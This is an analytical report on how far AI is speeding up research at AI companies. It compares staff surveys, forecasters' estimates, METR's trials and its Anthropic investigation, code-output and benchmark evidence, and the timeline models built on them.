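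These faults would all make the model look less capable, whereas enthusiasm and confusion about speed tend to make AI look more useful in the productivity surveys. METR recommended using neutral wording, surveying more people, adding a "very unlikely" option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage, and reporting how long each person had used the model. It also objected that a model could speed up progress enormously without replacing anyone, by doing all the engineering and analysis while people chose the research direction. A survey that asks only about replacement would miss that speedup.

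METR hopes to repeat its survey with the same participants, which would show whether those who forecast 2.5x for March 2027 report that figure then. It also wants companies to ask the same questions as one another, so that their answers can be compared.

METR has since investigated Anthropic, where it had access to internal surveys of uplift by team and interviewed about 15 key staff. According to Zvi, it found the self-reports "challenging to interpret". The 12x figure came from informal Slack polls, and The Indian Express reports that it was double what staff had said a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains are not the same as a company-wide speedup.

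## Forecasters' estimates and the models that use them

Even if staff polls are very weak evidence, forecasters who model the automation of AI research need some figure for the present speedup. A curve that starts at 1.3x reaches full automation much later than one that starts at 4x. Most forecasters have fallen back on their own judgment, and a few have published their estimates with a date and a reasonably clear definition:

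| Date | Forecaster | Quantity | Estimate | Implied speedup of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Lifland | Software progress | 1.1x | 1.07x |
| Start of 2026 | Greenblatt | Serial speedup of research engineering | 1.4x | at most 1.14x |
| Start of April 2026 | Greenblatt | The same, at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.6x | 1.15x to 1.2x (his own figure) |
| Later in April 2026 | Greenblatt | Serial labor acceleration at Anthropic | 1.55x | 1.18x |
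| Reported in August 2026 | Greenblatt | AI research labor as a whole | 1.7x | 1.23x |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Coding | 2x | at most 1.31x |

The last column puts the estimates on one scale, using Greenblatt's formula with a labor exponent of 0.55 and software as two thirds of overall progress. "At most" marks estimates for engineering or coding alone, since AI probably helps less with the rest of the staff's work. On this scale, the forecasters' estimates are much closer together than 1.1x and 2x are. Until autumn 2026, all three forecasters' published estimates implied that AI was speeding up overall progress by less than a third.

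Greenblatt gave his engineering figures in the April post for Redwood Research. He counts writing code, deciding what to build, designing it and meeting with other engineers as engineering. He attributed the rise from 1.4x to 1.6x in three months to better models and tools, and to people learning to use them and moving toward work suited to AI. He also deducted some of the speedup because code written with AI is sloppier, and often nobody fully understands it.

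He expected Anthropic to have a larger speedup than OpenAI, and Google DeepMind to have a much smaller one than either, because he rated DeepMind's models much lower at coding. But he thought most DeepMind staff might use Anthropic's models under a deal for compute, in which case DeepMind's speedup could be much larger.

Lifland gave his 1.1x estimate in reply to a reader who doubted that AI had meaningfully sped up lab research. He said the forecasting model already reflected that view with his median settings. AI 2027 had put the multiplier at 1.30x for the same month.

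Company leaders see far more data but have given less exact estimates. After METR's investigation, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its public August report, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI that was still less than a doubling. METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2x, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2x plausible.

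METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97x and 2x is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

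### How independent the estimates are

Kokotajlo bases his 2x estimate on three sources. METR's trials found a speedup of 1.04x to 1.2x, and he treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound because METR thinks developers who expected a lot from AI were less likely to take part. Anthropic's April survey gave 4x. Greenblatt privately gave him an estimate of 1.7x for research labor as a whole, and Kokotajlo presumes the figure for coding alone would be higher.

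The geometric mean of 1.04x, 1.7x and 4x is 1.9x, or 2.0x with METR's 1.2x in place of 1.04x. Kokotajlo's estimate is about the same, though he does not claim to have averaged these figures. Without the Anthropic survey's 4x, the geometric mean would be only 1.3x to 1.4x.

The forecasters also work together. Greenblatt's formula simplifies the AI Futures model, and in July 2026 he published a policy plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters. If Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x was wrong, Kokotajlo's 2x is probably wrong in the same direction.

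A forecasting panel could provide more independent answers, but panels, including the one in METR's pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, have mostly been asked about the future. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited readers to predict the year's benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and uplift, which is closer to asking about the present. Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions with clear outcomes, but nobody will ever announce the multiplier for a given month, so a panel's answer about the present could only be compared with other people's estimates.

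### Why the forecast moved back in December 2025

In a takeoff model, an early speedup compounds because AI that speeds up research brings forward the next AI, which speeds up research further. In the model behind AI 2027, this loop had a large effect well before AI could write all of a company's code. The forecasters replaced that model in December 2025, as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes.

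They compared the two models on the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can match a company whose programmers are all as good as its best one, work 30 times as fast and are 30 times as numerous. With median settings, the old model predicted January 2027 if the growth of METR's time horizons itself accelerated, and September 2028 if the growth stayed steady. The new model predicted December 2031, between 3.25 and 5 years later. The forecasters broke down the five-year difference as follows:

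| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less effect from AI speeding up research before full coding automation | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay comes from accounting for diminishing returns as good ideas get harder to find. The old model implicitly assumed that a permanent 2x speedup would double the growth of software efficiency forever.

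The forecasters also lowered the speedups they assumed for AIs between the present ones and the superhuman coder. Suppose AI speeds up software progress by 1.1x now and by 5x at full coding automation. Under the old rule, an AI halfway between those points in orders of magnitude of effective compute was also halfway in the logarithm of the multiplier, at about 2.3x. If the gain above 1x grows exponentially instead, from 0.1 to 4, the halfway speedup is about 1.6x. The forecasters attributed about half of the old model's excess to a bug and the rest to choosing too optimistic a rule. By their account, improvements to the model changed the forecast more than new evidence did.

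The new model still relied on time horizons. It extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI can complete until it reached a length that the forecasters guessed would correspond to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was uneasy about this because he didn't know whether the right length was a month or a hundred years of human work. He also worried that METR would have stopped measuring horizons by 2027, because long tasks are so expensive to build and test. He thought coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate "if only we had the data", for example from a good study every six months.

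Estimates of the current speedup had little influence on the next forecast either. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main reasons, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), were coding agents' progress on METR's tasks and their commercial success. They also gave a little weight to lab researchers' continued predictions that automated research was close. They revised their estimate of current parallel coding uplift because time had passed, but mentioned this only in a footnote among the minor changes.

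### Coding uplift as the anchor

By August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead thought they had enough evidence to extrapolate uplift. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they used uplift, time horizons and AI company revenue to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive. Uplift was their favorite of the three methods, and they gave it the most weight in their combined forecast. They were more confident about how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than about what time horizon or revenue it would correspond to, and they expected uplift to stay closer to an exponential trend than time horizons would.

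The simple version of the method uses three numbers: coding uplift today, the time (uplift − 1) takes to double, and the uplift at which a company has an Automated Coder. The method subtracts 1 because an AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1x, and the forecasters expect the gain above that level to grow exponentially. A rise from 1.1x to 1.2x therefore counts as one doubling, as does a rise from 2x to 3x.

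Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months and 20x for an Automated Coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. In general,

months to Automated Coder = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)),

where *u* is uplift today, *U* is uplift at the milestone and *d* is the doubling time in months. The table gives the results for a threshold of 20x, with the date counted from August 2026.

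| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 7 months | Date, if doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 months | 44 months | 62 months | spring 2030 |
| 1.3x | 21 months | 30 months | 42 months | February 2029 |
| 2x | 15 months | 21 months | 30 months | May 2028 |
| 4x | 9 months | 13 months | 19 months | September 2027 |

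The starting value matters less than the arguments about it might suggest. Starting from 4x instead of 1.3x makes the initial gain ten times larger but moves the arrival date only about 17 months earlier. An error in the doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole forecast. Someone who starts from 2x but expects the gain to double every seven months gets the same date as someone who starts from 1.3x and expects it to double every five months. If Kokotajlo had left the Anthropic survey out of his average and started from 1.3x or 1.4x, his date would be seven to nine months later.

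### Where the five months come from

Kokotajlo started from Anthropic's surveys. Around the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the median answer among heavy users of Claude Code was 1.25x, and in the April 2026 survey for Mythos Preview the figure was 4x. Over those seven months the gain (the multiplier minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months.

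He thought this was too fast, because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend for Anthropic's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters therefore dated the 4x to when a model this capable would have appeared on the old trend. This correction gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which implies that the old trend would have produced a model like Mythos Preview around October 2026, half a year after its release. Kokotajlo then lengthened the doubling time to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

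Other pairs of estimates give a wide range of doubling times by the same calculation:

| Who gave the estimates | Change in uplift | Months | Doubling time of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, with the earlier figure from memory | 1.2x to 1.5x, August 2024 to August 2025 | 12 | 9 months |
| Technical workers in METR's survey (value, median) | 1.3x to 2x, March 2025 to March 2026 | 12 | 7 months |
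| Greenblatt (research engineering) | 1.4x to 1.6x, January to April 2026 | 3 | 5 months |
| Anthropic staff, September to April surveys | 1.25x to 4x | 7 | 2 months |
| Anthropic staff, April survey to October polls | 4x to 12x | 6 | 3 months |

Greenblatt's two figures give almost exactly the five months that Kokotajlo chose, which is unsurprising if Greenblatt's opinion was one reason for the choice. The calculation is sensitive to rounding, since 1.5x instead of 1.6x would give nine months. METR's respondents expected much slower growth in the following year, from 2x to 2.5x, which is a doubling time of about 20 months. At that rate, getting from 2x to 20x would take more than seven years.

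Kokotajlo concedes that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this would not affect the doubling time much unless the bias had grown. The arithmetic mostly supports him. If staff exaggerate by a constant factor on a logarithmic scale, so that they report a true 1.55x as 4x, then the September figure of 1.25x corresponds to a true value of about 1.07x, and the gain doubles every 2.4 months instead of every two.

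However, Anthropic also changed the sample and the type of average between September and April. Choosing heavy users of Claude Code would have raised the September figure, and the switch from a median to a geometric mean probably raised the April one. These changes affect the doubling time in opposite directions, and nobody outside the company can tell which had the larger effect. The growth also wasn't steady, since the median stayed at 2x from November to February.

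Halstead doubted the recent pace for a different reason. Companies may have been catching up on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which could have made progress in 2026 unusually fast. He also thought it plausible that models' poor judgment and unreliable conduct would become the main obstacle to automated coding. If judgment and reliability improve more slowly than technical skill, the uplift trend that forecasters rely on could slow.

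### Whether 20x is enough to replace programmers

A reader of the August post asked how a speedup in coding could translate into a willingness to fire all the programmers. If AI contributes nothing without a person to direct it, even a very large uplift produces nothing once the people leave. If AI did 95% of a company's coding work instantly and people still had to do the other 5%, coding would be 20 times as fast, which is Kokotajlo's threshold, but the company would be foolish to fire its programmers.

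The forecasters' full model assumes that AI eventually learns to do every coding task. It represents the share of tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve in capability, with a ceiling above 100%, because a ceiling of exactly 100% would always leave some important task that people do better. The model calculates the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone from this curve, and the median result is 32x. Kokotajlo uses 20x in the simple version because the full model ignores the possibility that AI may complete coding tasks less efficiently than people do. Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x adds only three and a half months to the forecast.

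The reader's objection still applies to the evidence, because no current estimate of uplift measures how much of the work AI could do unsupervised. The curve's ceiling is an assumption. If a small share of coding tasks stays beyond AI's ability for years, uplift could follow the forecasters' trend to 20x without AI becoming an Automated Coder.

The full model uses estimates of current uplift in two places. First, the forecasters set the curve to reproduce today's uplift and its current doubling time, then use it to find the level of capability at which AI can do everything. Second, since August they have corrected an error that grows with the multiplier. The earlier version assumed that recent progress was about as fast as it would have been with people alone. If AI was already helping, that version underestimated how much software progress each improvement in time horizons had taken, then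 had AI-assisted research make that progress at its faster rate. This counted some of AI's help twice and made the forecast for the Automated Coder too early.

All three methods predicted similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo, who had guessed the inputs without first working out the results, took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the methods are not fully independent, because each feeds into the same AI Futures Model, with the same assumptions about compute, staff and the pace of software progress. They differ in how they choose the capability level that counts as an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift parameters.

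### Grading AI 2027 on uplift

The same forecasters have checked how closely events follow their scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a later note raised this to about 75%. A critic pointed out that the forecasters' own estimate put uplift at only 17% of what they had predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction.

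One reason for the low grade is that the forecasters have since lowered their estimate of the multiplier at the start of the story. AI 2027 gave 1.13x for April 2025 and 1.30x for December. Suppose the true values were 1.05x and 1.17x. The multiplier then grew by 0.12, about 70% of the predicted 0.17. Measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.13x, it rose by only 0.04, about a quarter of the predicted rise, because the first 0.08 of growth only brought it up to that starting point. The forecasters say that the low grade reflects a real way in which the world is behind their schedule, but that "pace" is a less natural description for uplift than for other measures.

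Predictions of benchmark scores and revenues can be checked against published values. But to grade their uplift predictions, the forecasters had to compare their 2025 guesses with their 2026 guesses, so revising the 2025 estimate changed the grade even without any new event. In August they also began estimating uplift separately for public models and for models used only inside the companies, instead of using one number for both.

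These grades affect the forecast. AI 2027 predicted full coding automation at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 28, and automation would arrive in August 2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his August forecast one month earlier to account for this.

### The November revision

METR's investigation of Anthropic changed the forecasts more than any survey had. Five days after its release, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by 1.7x. METR had attributed about 80% of a roughly twofold speedup to AI, which is about 1.74x (2^0.8) if the 80% is measured on a logarithmic scale, or 1.8x if it is 80% of the extra speed.

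In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three forecasters', had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November. The new figure is for overall progress, so it implies a much larger effect than Greenblatt's private 1.7x, which was for labor. With Greenblatt's constants, a 1.7x speedup of overall progress requires software progress to be about 2.05 times as fast and labor about 3.7 times as fast. That labor speedup is close to the 4x that Anthropic's staff had reported in April and that most forecasters had discounted heavily. The match doesn't show that the staff polls are accurate in general, because by October users of the best internal model were reporting 12x, which would speed up overall progress by about 2.9x with the same constants.

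The forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before November, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

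They checked the new date with several extrapolations, and estimates of current and past uplift went into three of them:

- Extending the growth of self-reported labor uplift gives mid-2028, the latest date of any method. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential may be too conservative here, but that staff may also be too bullish about their own uplift.
- Extending the amount of uplift that AI gains with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives December 2027 if the self-reports are accurate. If AI provided no meaningful speedup a year earlier, it gives July 2027.
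- Keeping only those simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7x in November 2026 gives February 2027. Adding the condition that the speedup was 1.2x in May gives a later date.

A lower estimate of the past speedup can therefore lead to an earlier forecast for full automation. If AI contributed nothing a year ago, the speedup must have grown faster to reach its current level, and faster growth would bring full automation sooner. The 1.2x figure for May matches the upper end of Greenblatt's April guess. If the speedup rises from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months, the gain above 1x doubles about every 3.3 months, faster than the five-month doubling time that Kokotajlo assumed in August for coding.

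This revision relies heavily on METR's central estimate. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the measured acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other companies. If the true acceleration is 1.4x and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI is speeding up overall progress by about 1.3x. With Greenblatt's constants, that corresponds to a labor acceleration of about 2x, which would not have required forecasters to revise their estimates much.

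METR preferred a figure near 2x partly because of evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. One skeptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They had not determined why their August model had been so far off.

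The revision drew criticism from two directions. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with moving forecasts to earlier dates, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks the forecasters should have made much of this change months ago, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace all along. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts like these greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research tasks. By his reading of OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that its agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's trend predicts. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had released nothing as detailed, so his evidence and METR's mostly cover different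 companies.

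## Comparing the answers with output, trials and trends

If AI speeds up a company's researchers, they should produce more work, finish a given task sooner and improve the company's models faster. Researchers have looked for all three effects. None of the results directly measures the progress multiplier, and interpreting them involves some of the same guesswork as answering the surveys.

### Merged code at Anthropic

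In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged on average eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note, Kwa worked out what this implies about researchers' speed at their whole job. His simplest model treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning, writing and talking to colleagues. If coding took a fraction *β* of a researcher's time before AI, code output has since grown by a factor *M*, and AI doesn't help with anything else, then

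researcher uplift = *M*^*β*.

With half of the time spent on coding, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83x. This is a serial labor acceleration, so it can be compared directly with Greenblatt's 1.55x.

Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time. He says this is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, and he keeps it fixed despite being quite unsure of it. At 30%, the same eightfold increase gives an uplift of 1.9x, and at 70%, 4.3x. His conclusion that uplift exceeds 2x holds only if coding took more than a third of researchers' time.

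He tested another assumption more thoroughly. Code may be of little use without more of everything else, or it may partly replace other work. Kwa varied the elasticity of substitution between the two, which is low when they need each other and high when one can stand in for the other:

| Elasticity of substitution | Hourly coding speedup needed for 8x code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
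|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift is nearly the same whether or not code can replace other work, because two effects cancel out. If code is useless without other work, faster coders spend more of their hours on that other work, so they can only have produced eight times the code if AI made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time. If code can replace other work, they code nearly all day, and a modest speedup is enough to produce that much code. The close match is partly luck, since the effects cancel exactly (to a first approximation) at a 7.4-fold increase in code, which is close to eight.

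Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than important code, and got 2.3x to 2.7x. His central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5x. He thinks the total could be higher, because even a 1.3x speedup on the rest of the job would raise 2.83x to 3.2x.

All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who could use AI added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per finished change. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the model with two kinds of code gives a speedup of 1.8x to 2.1x. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. He is less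 sure that he can rule out two other explanations, that some of the code is work nobody would have bothered to do by hand and that researchers write more code because it has become fun.

Nate Rush, a METR colleague who commented on a draft, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and around half of what remains after adjusting for that is nearly worthless, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of 1.6x, almost exactly Greenblatt's figure. Rush also worries about who counts as a contributor. Anthropic includes anyone who has merged code in the past twelve months, and Kwa thinks changes in that group are unlikely to matter much. The eightfold increase is consistent with uplifts of both 1.6x and 2.8x, and Anthropic could settle most of the disagreement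 with internal data on what its new code does.

### Work on Codex and NanoGPT

OpenAI develops its coding agent Codex in public, so outsiders can examine the changes. Epoch AI asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each of 7,524 merged changes by hand, and took the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each day on which any of 41 core contributors worked on the code.

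| Quarter | Days with at least 12 hours of work by hand | Days with at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 15% | 2% |
| Q3 2025 | 7% | 1% |
| Q4 2025 | 7% | 1% |
| Q1 2026 | 18% | 5% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 25% | 8% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of work by hand in a normal day, so AI almost certainly helped on those days. Most of the growth came in 2026, as it did in Anthropic's code. The first quarter includes only 101 days of work, so the apparent dip afterwards may be noise.

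Epoch AI treats these hours as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler. The hours therefore correspond to uplift on new tasks, the measure that Cadillac tasks inflate. Even so, 75% of the days in the latest quarter came in below 12 hours, or 1.5 times an eight-hour day. An engineer who did four times an unaided day's work on Codex would reach 32 hours. But the engineers may have spent much of each day on meetings, reviews or private code, so a low total doesn't necessarily mean a small speedup.

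The AI judges are also unreliable about absolute amounts. They agreed closely on which changes were bigger, but for a typical change the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. This disagreement matters more for the level than for the trend.

Staff surveys can easily miss the research that agents do independently. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. METR then gave agents more than $10,000 to spend and looked for the budget at which people would have done better with the same money. For the best models in July 2026, that budget was at most about $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only lucky measurements, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8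 made real improvements.

METR considers these gains modest next to the total spent on human labor. The test leaves out people working with agents, which is how staff at AI companies mostly use them, so it is evidence about only one part of the multiplier, which looked small in July, at least on this problem.

### What the trials can correct

Trials avoid the question of what a line of code is worth, because developers choose each task before anyone decides whether they may use AI. In the best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each on projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards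 believed it had cut it by 20%.

Experts who weren't rating themselves were less accurate. Given detailed information about the study, economists predicted that AI would cut time by 39%, and machine learning experts, some of them at frontier labs, predicted 38%. Both predictions amount to a speedup of about 1.6x, but the measured effect was 0.84x, a slowdown.

The trial also shows how counting output can mislead. Developers took 1.19 times as long to finish tasks with AI, but by Kwa's rough central estimate they wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per finished change. Their lines per hour therefore rose by about half even though they finished tasks more slowly.

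Correcting the 2026 surveys for the error the developers made gives very different results depending on how the error is measured. It was 39 percentage points of working time, but it was also a factor of about 1.5 in speed, because the developers believed they were working at 1.25x and were really working at 0.84x.

| Reported speedup | After adding 39 points to the time taken | After dividing by 1.5 |
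|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.1x | 1.3x |
| 4x | 1.6x | 2.7x |
| 12x | 2.1x | 8x |

The first method turns the 4x from Anthropic's April survey into Greenblatt's estimate, but this match is weak evidence because the method can never give a speedup above 2.6x, however much AI helps. The second assumes that people exaggerate by the same factor whether AI helps them a lot or slows them down, and there is no evidence for this either.

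There are other reasons not to apply the correction to Anthropic's staff in 2026. Most developers in the trial used the code editor Cursor, but fewer than half had used it before. Their projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might have caused the slowdown and found evidence that five did, many of them specific to this kind of work. Anthropic's staff had used coding agents for much longer, with far better models, and often on code that AI had written. They might misjudge their speed by less, or by more because they now rarely do comparable work by hand.

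METR's later trial, which began in August 2025, should have given a more current figure. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR estimated that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less. These are speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x, the source of the 1.04x to 1.2x that Kokotajlo used. The confidence intervals are 0.92x to 1.6x for returning developers and 0.92x to 1.18x for new recruits, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect. The interval for returning developers also includes the 1.5x that Anthropic's staff reported at about the time the trial began.

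The larger problem is that some tasks were left out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Suppose tasks like that would have made up 30% of a developer's hours by hand, and AI sped up the other 70% by only 1.04x. The developer's true speedup would be about 1.4x. If those tasks made up half the hours, it would be 1.9x.

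METR believes that only a minority of developers and tasks went missing in this way, which limits the bias. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, and such people are common at AI companies. The trial is therefore decent evidence that many experienced programmers gained little from AI in late 2025, but poor evidence about gains at Anthropic.

### What a benchmark trend would reveal

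A company that makes progress faster should have better models. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a convenient measure because it has grown steadily. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, puts the index's growth after April 2024 at about 15 points a year. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167.

At the old rate, those 13 months would have added about 16 points. The table shows how many points various multipliers for overall progress would have added if applied throughout, and the labor acceleration each requires under Greenblatt's formula.

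| Multiplier for overall progress | Labor acceleration required | Expected rise in 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1x | 16 points |
| 1.2x | 1.6x | 20 points |
| 1.5x | 2.8x | 24 points |
| 2x | 5.3x | 33 points |
| Observed | | 17 points |

A 1.2x multiplier could easily go unnoticed in this trend, because it would add only about three points and single models can deviate by more than that. A 2x multiplier lasting the whole period would have added 16 points, which would be obvious, but one that began three months before the end would have added fewer than four.

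A larger effect could still go undetected. AI might have made up for a slowdown, perhaps one caused by good ideas running out, and so kept the line straight. The index also tracks only the best model from any company, so it could miss an acceleration at a company that was catching up with the leader. Benchmark trends lag behind research, because new methods affect scores only after a company has trained a model with them.

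Anthropic's own version of the index caused more excitement. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written that spring by the blogger Todd, reported that Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two on that index. That threefold pace is far too large for AI assistance to explain. By Greenblatt's formula, it would require a labor acceleration of about 12x, and the staff who built the model had rated its predecessor's help at 2x. Todd accepted a labor speedup of about 1.6x, which he converted to 1.2x for overall progress. He thought the jump was more likely due to chance, to Anthropic catching up, or to an unusually large amount of training compute, since the new model cost about five times as much to use.

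By November there was a year of data. The Indian Express reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's index had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. The Associated Press quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which removes one of Todd's explanations.

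If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, as METR judged, the interval for AI's effect on overall progress is 1.4x to 2.3x. Greenblatt's formula converts this to an average labor acceleration of 2.3x to 7x over the year. Kwa's 2.5x and the April survey's 4x fall inside that range, while 12x and Greenblatt's 1.55x fall outside it. Greenblatt's estimate was for April, though, and the average includes later months with better models. The interval reflects only the statistical uncertainty in the scores, not doubts about the 80%, which METR based mostly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

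### Anthropic's threshold of a doubling

Anthropic's official conclusions rest on a coarser comparison. In July, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Its August risk report also put the speedup below 2x, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). These statements don't rebut the staff surveys. By Greenblatt's formula, even a true 4x for all staff would leave overall progress at 1.75x, which is under the threshold, so the result is consistent with both 1.55x and 4x.

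A 12x speedup across the whole company would exceed the threshold, but the autumn polls came after the August report and covered only users of the best internal model. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

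In September, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. This depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the research that produces the next one. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds one:

- The return to research, meaning how fast software improves relative to the growth in research effort. They set this to 1, because both had been roughly tripling every year.
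- The gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The number of index points gained when software efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit of its natural logarithm). Their estimate is 6.5.

The second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues used the 4x speedup from Anthropic's April survey, which they consider very likely an overestimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the evidence for any speedup was inconclusive. A rise from 1x to 4x over those 16 points is about 9% per point.

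This estimate takes its key number from the survey, so it can't independently check the survey. It also treats a speedup of labor as a gain in total research effort. Applying Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 to labor lowers the 9% to about 5%.

If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as the author at Epoch AI guessed, while research effort still triples, the required gain drops from 15% to about 7% per point, which is below the 9% but still above the 5%. Research effort may also have been growing faster, which would raise the required gain again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

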